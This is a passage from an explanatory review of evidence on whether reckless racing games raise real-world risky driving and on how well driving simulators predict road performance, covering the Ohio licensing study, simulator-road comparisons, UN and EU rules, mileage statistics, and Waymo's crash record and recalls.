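Here a is how much the reckless games changed a rating, and b is how strongly that rating predicts risk-taking when the type of game and the other six ratings stay the same. For felt competence, the players' sense of being skilful, a was 2.073 and b was 0.253, which gives 0.524 seconds. For flow, the feeling of being so absorbed that one forgets everything else, a was 1.184 and b was −0.276, which gives −0.326. In full, the sum is

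0.659 = 0.242 (direct) + 0.524 (competence) − 0.326 (flow) + 0.219 (five other ratings).

On this reading, reckless games increase risk-taking by making people feel more skilful, but reduce it by absorbing them more deeply. The first effect is plausible and resembles Gregersen's finding that learners who practised emergency manoeuvres to build skill rated their ability more highly but were no more skilled. It would also mean that the games affect risk-taking at least partly by lowering perceived risk.

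The finding about flow is harder to believe. Flow alone had almost no correlation with the Vienna score (0.08). Its negative effect appears only after the model adjusts for the other ratings, several of which overlap heavily with flow, and such effects can easily disappear in new data. Felt competence alone did correlate with the score (0.28).

Stollberg and Lange's data do not establish their conclusion that the playing experience fully explains the effect. They base it on the direct part not being significant (p = 0.50), but that part could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.95 seconds, so it could be zero or larger than the whole measured effect. The indirect parts added together were not significant either, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.96. The researchers also could not randomly assign how players felt, and people who are confident by temperament may both feel competent in a game and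 wait longer in the test.

The researchers also gave the two groups different instructions, telling one to drive as fast as possible and win, and the other to win while respecting the norms of driving and avoiding collisions. Three days of reminders to drive properly could make people more cautious in a traffic test whatever game they played, and the study had no neutral group for comparison.

### The meta-analysis and missing null results

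In 2011 Fischer and other colleagues pooled 105 effect sizes from studies with more than 80,000 participants. The average effect was g = 0.41. Like d, g is a difference in standard deviations, but with a small correction for sample size. In a simple comparison of two groups, an effect of this size would mean that the average person in the exposed group scored higher than about 66 percent of the other group.

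This estimate covers all kinds of media that glorify risk, not just racing games, and the outcomes include smoking, drinking and risky sex as well as driving. The racing-game experiments had a few dozen people each, so they can make up only a tiny fraction of the 80,000 participants. The analysis also mixes experiments with surveys, which cannot fully separate the effect of the media from the tastes of the people who choose them.

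Pooling studies doesn't correct for results that never reach a journal. Vorderer and Klimmt's study is one example, and Fischer's run of positive results gives some reason to suspect others. Fischer and colleagues cite the consistency of their four experiments as a sign that the effect is reliable, but experiments this small should often miss a real effect. If the true effect were 0.7 standard deviations and the groups were of equal size, all four would reach significance only about one time in ten, even allowing for the one-sided test in the first. If the true effect were 0.41, the chance would be about 1 in 300. The team may have been lucky, but small studies are also easier to publish when their results are positive, so the published estimates are probably too high.

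### Following young people until they drive

The experiments last between 20 minutes and three days, while enthusiasts play for years. Surveys can cover those years, as well as real driving, but they rely on what people admit to.

In *Video games and adolescents' intentions to take risks in traffic* (2008), Beullens, Roe and Van den Bulck surveyed 2,193 adolescents. Those who played one standard deviation more than average had attitudes about 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to risky driving (standardised effect 0.171). By itself, this effect accounts for roughly 3 percent of the differences in these attitudes. The attitudes strongly predicted whether the adolescents intended to drive riskily for fun.

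The same researchers, Beullens, Roe and van den Bulck, then followed 354 Belgian adolescents for two years. They report in *Excellent gamer, excellent driver?* that gaming predicted later risky driving, through attitudes and intentions, even after they adjusted for aggression and sensation-seeking. The participants were 17 or 18 at the start and had no licence, so they are unlikely to have chosen the games because they already drove fast.

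Møller's *Har videospil indflydelse på unges bilkørsel?* (2011), a Danish summary, reports that frequent players were more likely to speed and drive recklessly, as people do in the games, but that gaming had no effect on their attitudes to drink-driving, which the games do not feature. If the games merely attracted people who break rules, one would expect those people to be more relaxed about drink-driving too. *Exposure to Movie Reckless Driving in Early Adolescence* similarly found that exposure to reckless driving in films predicted later reckless driving but not inattentive driving. This result is hard to reconcile with Fischer's finding that only active players are affected, because film audiences only watch.

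A fondness for cars and speed could lead a teenager to play driving games and later to drive fast, but not to drink, so it could produce the same pattern even if the games had no effect. *Driving game playing as a predictor of adolescents' unlicensed driving in Flanders* (2013) studied 1,104 adolescents. The odds of having driven without a licence were 3.7 times as high for those who played driving games at least a few times a week as for those who never played. If 10 percent of non-players had done it, this would mean 29 percent of frequent players had. Gaming predicted unlicensed driving better than sex, sensation-seeking or perception of risk did. Teenagers who love cars are also the most likely to drive one before they are allowed to, so this could reflect their interest in cars rather than a strong effect of the games.

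*Self-concept as a risky driver* (2016) partly addresses this by surveying members of car and racing clubs, who presumably all like cars. It linked racing games to self-reported driving violations through people's view of themselves as risky drivers, as Fischer's theory predicts. But it was a single survey, and people who already drive dangerously may accurately see themselves as risky drivers and enjoy games that match how they drive.

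In the United States, Jay Hull and colleagues surveyed a much larger group every eight months, starting when participants were 10 to 14 years old. Live Science's *Video Games With Reckless Driving May Play Out in Real Life* describes an early analysis of 6,522 of them. Those who had played Grand Theft Auto III were later about twice as likely to report tailgating as those who had not, and 1.7 times as likely to report being pulled over by police. The analysis adjusted for sensation-seeking and earlier reckless driving. Playing Spiderman II had no such association, so the result does not apply to gaming in general.

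The adjustment for earlier driving can't have done much for participants who had been too young to drive. Children who play a game rated for adults may also have parents who supervise both their gaming and their driving less closely. In Dartmouth's *New Study* (2014), James Sargent, who worked on the research with Hull, says that the possible effects of violent games extend beyond driving to substance use and risky sex. Hull argues that people become what they pretend to be, so playing a deviant character changes a teenager's identity. But an existing difference between teenagers who play such games and those who don't would produce much the same pattern. The broad American pattern also differs from the Belgian one, in which gaming predicted only the kinds of risk that the games contain.

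Adjusting for sensation-seeking can bias the answer in either direction. A short questionnaire measures the trait imperfectly, so some of the difference between thrill-seekers and others remains after adjustment and looks like an effect of the games. On the other hand, people in Fischer's last experiment scored higher on sensation-seeking after 20 minutes of playing or watching a reckless game. If games increase sensation-seeking, adjusting for it removes part of their effect.

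### Crashes and recent research

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a preregistered replication of the racing-game effect, in which researchers commit to a sample size and analysis before collecting data. No study from 2021 to 2026 appears to have compared people's racing-game habits with police or insurance records of their crashes.

A study would need many participants to detect whether driving games increase crashes. Beullens and Van den Bulck (2013), in *Predicting Young Drivers' Car Crashes*, followed 471 young people for five years, starting before they had a licence, and recorded whether they had been in a crash. Suppose half of a group this size plays driving games, and playing raises the share who crash from 20 to 25 percent. That would be a serious increase, but a study of 471 people would have only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

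## Whether performance in a simulator predicts performance on the road

Crashes are so rare that most studies cannot record enough of them, so driving schools, licensing offices and software developers would like to use a simulator score in place of years of driving on the road.

A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it produces the same values as real driving, and relative validity if it ranks driving conditions in the same order. Suppose drivers slow to 30 kilometres an hour outside a real school and to 50 at real roadworks, but to 36 and 60 in a simulator. The simulated speeds are a fifth too high, but drivers still go more slowly past the school than the roadworks, so the simulator has relative but not absolute validity for speed.

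The same distinction applies to driving software. Here are invented collision rates per 100,000 kilometres for three policies:

| Policy | Road | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 30 | 3 |

Simulator 1 overstates every policy's rate fivefold but ranks the policies correctly, while Simulator 2 gets the average rate exactly right but ranks the most dangerous policy as the safest. A developer choosing between versions of its software should therefore prefer Simulator 1. A regulator deciding whether any version is safe enough needs the real rates, and could get them from Simulator 1 only after road tests showed that its figures were five times too high.

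A simulator can also rank situations correctly without ranking people correctly. It may show that drivers generally slow down near a school without showing which of two drivers slows down more. Road designers can work without that information, but licensing offices need it to assess individual drivers.

### Why good training can give bad predictions

A simulator can be useful for training without predicting performance on the road. Novice drivers trained on RAPT's still photographs learned where to look on real roads, but a score on photographs would be a poor basis for predicting how well someone brakes. GigaFlow's simulated traffic includes drivers who run red lights and brake for no reason. Driving among them is useful practice, but a collision rate measured in such traffic should differ from the rate on any real street.

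Conversely, a test can sort drivers accurately without teaching them anything, as an eye test does. The newer open-loop score predicted closed-loop results in CARLA quite well, even though recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of recovering from a mistake.

Practising on a simulator test can make its scores a poor predictor of later driving. In Teasdale's study of drivers with mild cognitive impairment, low error counts at the end of training did not predict how the drivers performed six months later, even in the same simulator. A licensing office that used a simulator test would have the same problem once driving schools began to teach the test.

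### The Ohio licensing study

Some of the best evidence about people comes from Ohio, where applicants for a driving licence took a virtual driving assessment just before their road test. The software simulated common types of serious crash, which an examiner cannot stage on a public street, and took several dozen measures of how applicants braked, accelerated and steered. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, whose researchers led the study, it covered 16,914 drivers under 25 who passed the road test between July 2017 and December 2019. The researchers linked the drivers' virtual assessment results to police crash records up to mid-March 2020.

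Elizabeth Walshe and colleagues give the main results in *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023):

| Drivers | Crash risk compared with average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best group ("No Issues") | 10% lower | 13% to 6% lower |
| Worst group ("Major Issues with Dangerous Behavior") | 11% higher | 1% to 22% higher |
| Licensed at age 18 | 16% higher | 6% to 27% higher |

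The simulator therefore has some relative validity for the outcome that matters most. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the wealth of the driver's neighbourhood.

It predicts very poorly which individual drivers will crash, though. If 10 in 100 new drivers crashed in their first year, about 9 in 100 of the best group would crash, and about 11 in 100 of the worst. Under the study's statistical model, if one driver from each group eventually crashes, the one from the worst group crashes first about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Refusing a licence to everyone in the worst group would turn away 89 people who would not have crashed that year for every 11 who would.

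Some of this weakness has causes outside the simulator. Crashes depend on luck, on other drivers and on how far someone drives, so even a perfect measure of skill would predict them badly. The study also left out everyone who failed the road test that day. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Predicting Crash Risk In Young Drivers* reports that people in the two "Major Issues" groups were more likely to fail, so this exclusion removed some of the drivers who did poorly in the simulator.

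Age is a useful comparison because licensing offices already record it. Being licensed at 18 was associated with a larger increase in crash risk than being in the worst simulator group. In Ohio, applicants under 18 must take driver education and then drive under restrictions, while applicants 18 or over are exempt from both. The 18-year-olds may crash more because they lack training or because they can drive in more dangerous conditions. The study measured time to first crash rather than crashes per kilometre, so it can't separate these explanations.

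One of the researchers, Flaura Winston, invented a virtual driving assessment and part-owns Diagnostic Driving, the company that sells the one used in Ohio. The hospital has licensed the technology to the company, so she and the hospital could both gain if other states adopt the test. The interest is declared, and the researchers could not influence which drivers the police recorded as having crashed. A sceptic might therefore see no reason to dismiss the result, but still want people with no stake in the product to repeat the study in another state.

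A cheaper test, using a racing simulator whose complete set-up can cost less than $1,000, has much weaker support. In *Feasibility and Validity of a Low-Cost Racing Simulator in Driving Assessment*, Tiu, Harmon and colleagues (2020) tested 41 stroke patients in a research simulator with a full-size driving compartment, and then in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa, using its slowest car. Some scores from the two simulators correlated with each other and with tests of attention and planning.

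The researchers used two paper tests to calculate each patient's probability of failing a road test, which the patients did not take as part of the study. They then asked whether the simulator scores could distinguish patients with a probability of 25 percent or less from those with a probability of 70 percent or more. The result shows that simulators and paper tests measure some of the same abilities, but not that either simulator predicts driving. The comparison also leaves out patients between the two cutoffs, the ones a clinic most needs help with.

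### Running the same tests in both worlds

With software, engineers can run the same test in a simulator and in a physical vehicle, and compare the outcomes one by one. Suppose they run 1,000 scenarios both ways:

| | Real car fails | Real car passes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car fails | 12 | 38 |
| Simulated car passes | 8 | 942 |

The simulator and the road give the same result in 954 cases, or 95.4 percent. A simulator in which the car never failed would be useless, yet it would match the road in 98 percent of cases. The failure counts are more informative. The simulator predicted 12 of the 20 real failures, and only 12 of the 50 failures it predicted were real.

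The 38 false alarms waste engineers' time, but the 8 missed failures can hurt someone and are harder to find. Because track time is expensive, a team has good reason to repeat mainly the tests that the car failed in simulation. Those repeats expose the false alarms but leave the missed failures to be discovered on the road.

Andrea Stocco and colleagues made an early comparison of simulated and physical testing in *Mind the Gap!* (2021), using a small-scale car and its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car. They tested both with accidental disturbances and with adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a network fail. Even with a faithful twin, they found shortcomings serious enough to threaten test methods that use only virtual cars.

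They also identified set-ups in which engineers could skip the physical test, either because the outcome was the same as in the simulator or because the policy's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict the physical outcome. For example, a network that gives widely varying steering commands for nearly the same image may be close to failing even if it completes the simulated drive. Measuring uncertainty as well as passes and failures is a sensible way to learn more from a simulator, though the evidence here comes from a small car.

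Comparisons using full-size vehicles have so far been weaker. Huang and colleagues' van had easier tasks in Madison than in CARLA, so its results are little evidence of CARLA's validity. Drivers used one of comma.ai's two simulator-trained policies more than the other, but both had passed every simulated lane-centring test, so those tests could not rank them, however realistic the simulation was.

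When a simulator ranks policies in the same order as the road, the match is weaker evidence if there are few policies. A random ranking would match the road order half the time with two policies, 1 time in 6 with three, and 1 time in 24 with four. A perfect match therefore needs at least four policies to reach the usual 5 percent significance level, and the policies have to be different enough that nobody could have guessed the order. NVIDIA's comparison of two simulators had four policies, but their order was easy to guess.

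The results from Bewley's country lane and the 1:43-scale racetrack are more discouraging. Errors on recorded images did not predict which policy would drive better on the lane, and simulated lap times did not predict it on the racetrack. These cases show that a developer should check a ranking of policies on a real vehicle before relying on it. They don't prove that simulators generally rank policies badly, because researchers are more likely to describe a surprising reversal than an expected agreement.

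### What regulators require of simulated evidence

Regulators have used simulation alongside road tests rather than in place of them. The method developed at the United Nations combines several kinds of evidence, so that one kind can reveal problems that another does not. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed Global Technical Regulation that would require virtual, track and real-world testing. The manufacturer would also have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its system can safely do all of the driving, and monitor the vehicles after they enter service.

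Under the new UN rules, simulated results count only if manufacturers show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules also require the automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, gives a fuller idea of what credibility means. It asks about five properties of a simulation:

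- capability, meaning what the simulation can represent and what risks its limits create
- accuracy, meaning how closely it reproduces real measurements
- correctness, meaning whether its data and algorithms are sound
- usability, meaning what training and experience its operators need
- fitness for purpose, meaning whether it suits the system and the conditions under assessment

In practice, fitness for purpose may be the most demanding of these. A manufacturer could show that its simulated car brakes within a few centimetres of the real one on dry tarmac, but that result would not support a claim about braking on snow. Simulators are most attractive for studying events that are hardest to validate, such as near-misses. A good match in ordinary traffic provides little support for a simulated near-miss, because ordinary traffic contains few near-misses to compare it with.

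The UN's rules are not yet in force. Its vehicle standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026. Under the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object to the draft regulation, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the forum adopted them. The draft will fail if more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement object. Otherwise it will be considered adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The separate Global Technical Regulation is meant for a wider set of countries, including the United States, which does not belong to the 1958 agreement.

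### How many miles are enough

Even a perfect simulator would leave the question of how much driving is enough. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

e^(−λn).

If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). If this chance is below 5 percent, an event-free drive of n miles is good evidence that the true rate is lower than λ. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/n, which is approximately 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which states that after n miles with no events, the rate is at most about 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

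The rule applies to any count of zero, including World Engine's drive in Shanghai without an intervention. comma.ai's policy passed all 24 of its simulated lane-centring tests, but a policy that fails about one test in eight could also do that.

American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that an automated car's rate is no higher, its developer needs 250 million miles (3 / 0.000000012), or about 400 million kilometres, without a death. One death raises the requirement to roughly 395 million miles.

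A system exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of passing a test that requires 250 million miles without a death. A system with one fifth of the human death rate would average 0.6 deaths over that distance and would pass 55 percent of the time.

GigaFlow simulated about a billion miles in under ten days. A billion simulated miles without a death would put an upper bound of 0.3 per 100 million miles on the simulated death rate, a quarter of the human rate. But if the real car had fatal crashes ten times as often as the simulated one, perhaps because real pedestrians do things that simulated ones don't, the bound on the road would be 3 per 100 million, two and a half times the human rate. More simulated miles would lower the simulated bound, but measuring the ratio between the real and simulated rates requires real driving.

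### Waymo's road record

Waymo is the one company with enough published driverless mileage for a serious comparison with people. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of average drivers covering the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Fewer crashes than human drivers | Reduction |
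|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 55 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 357 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 841 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 87 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 56 | 86% |

The first row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. Assuming the 58 is exact, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85 to 99 percent.

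The crash rates for human drivers depend partly on estimates. Waymo raises the injury benchmark because people don't report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the districts where its cars drive most, and both adjustments are reasonable, the second because crowded areas have more crashes.

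An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports this. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The results by city ranged from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

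The institute's researchers had to do a lot of work before making comparisons. Several companies had reported 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged, and the researchers judged that only 22 percent were serious enough for a person to report. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

Waymo has driven more than the 250 million miles given by the rule of three, but this does not establish that its fatality rate is below the human one. The rule applies only if there were no deaths in those miles, and Waymo reports fatal and serious-injury crashes as a single figure. The human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles also includes rural roads and freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. The company says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

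Waymo had earlier used simulation to make something close to a prediction. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, near Phoenix, and replaced each human driver with the company's driving software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's later record in Phoenix, with 89.5 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, is at least consistent with these results.

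The two results cover different outcomes and probably different software, so comparing them is not a proper validation. Reconstructing human crashes also cannot reveal mistakes that only the computer makes, though it can show that the computer avoids the mistakes of drunk and distracted people.

Of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions, by far the largest category. *Rise of the machines*, the full version of the insurance institute's study, indicates that other drivers cause most of these. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. Developers often dismiss simulated crashes from behind as artefacts, because replayed traffic cannot brake to avoid the car. Most of them probably are, but a car can also make such crashes more likely by braking unexpectedly, so developers who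 dismiss them all may miss some real warnings.

### Faults that appeared on the road

Waymo's recalls reveal driving faults that mostly don't appear in its crash figures. These recalls are software updates, so the cars usually stay in service. In May 2025 the company recalled 1,212 driving systems because cars with older software could hit gates, chains and similar barriers (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025).

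In the best-documented case, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove past, although American drivers must stop for these buses. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles that December. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

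The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), reports no collisions from this behaviour, so a crash rate would not have revealed it. The 25 violations should be compared with the number of stopped school buses the cars met. That failure rate may have been high, even though 25 violations are very few per mile.

The filing covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. Updates complicate any argument from accumulated mileage. The rule of three assumes that the same driver covers all the miles, but Waymo's total combines many software versions, and millions of good miles with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

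Waymo's fix does not seem to have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was on every car. Waymo evaluates each release before using it on the road. If NHTSA confirms that the fix failed, that evaluation must have missed something, but the failure would not show whether the problem was in simulation, track tests or the choice of scenarios.

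Other recalls followed in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that encountered a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road on 20 April and could not cross it. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 systems that could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving (NHTSA, 2026).

Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway closures again in November. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that California banned the cars from its freeways after several incidents, including one where a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and issued two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that these covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police used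 hand signals. Waymo's safety comparison covers only surface streets, so its 95 percent reduction doesn't apply to the freeway faults.

The recalls show that the cars had these faults, but not that the faults came from training in a simulator. Floods, roadblocks and hand signals from police officers are hard to simulate, but they are also rare in recorded driving, and a car can mishandle them because of its sensors, its map or a badly written rule.

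### What the record reveals about simulation

Waymo's good results cannot be credited to simulation. The company combines road and simulated miles when it describes its software's experience. Its cars also have laser sensors, can get help from a remote human, and are never driven drunk. The crash rate measures how well the whole service works. Isolating the effect of simulation would require a comparison with the same cars developed without it, and no such cars are on the road.

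Comparing Waymo's earlier years with its later ones is little help in judging how its simulators affected its driving record, because its sensors, software and cities changed too. Its newest simulator, the Waymo World Model, arrived too late to explain most of that record.

There may be no fixed share of a car's driving performance that can be credited to simulation. Simulated scenes often start from real recordings, so a company with fewer real miles would also have poorer simulations. Remonda and colleagues' race car needed both simulated and real data to drive reliably, so its success can't sensibly be divided into a percentage from each.
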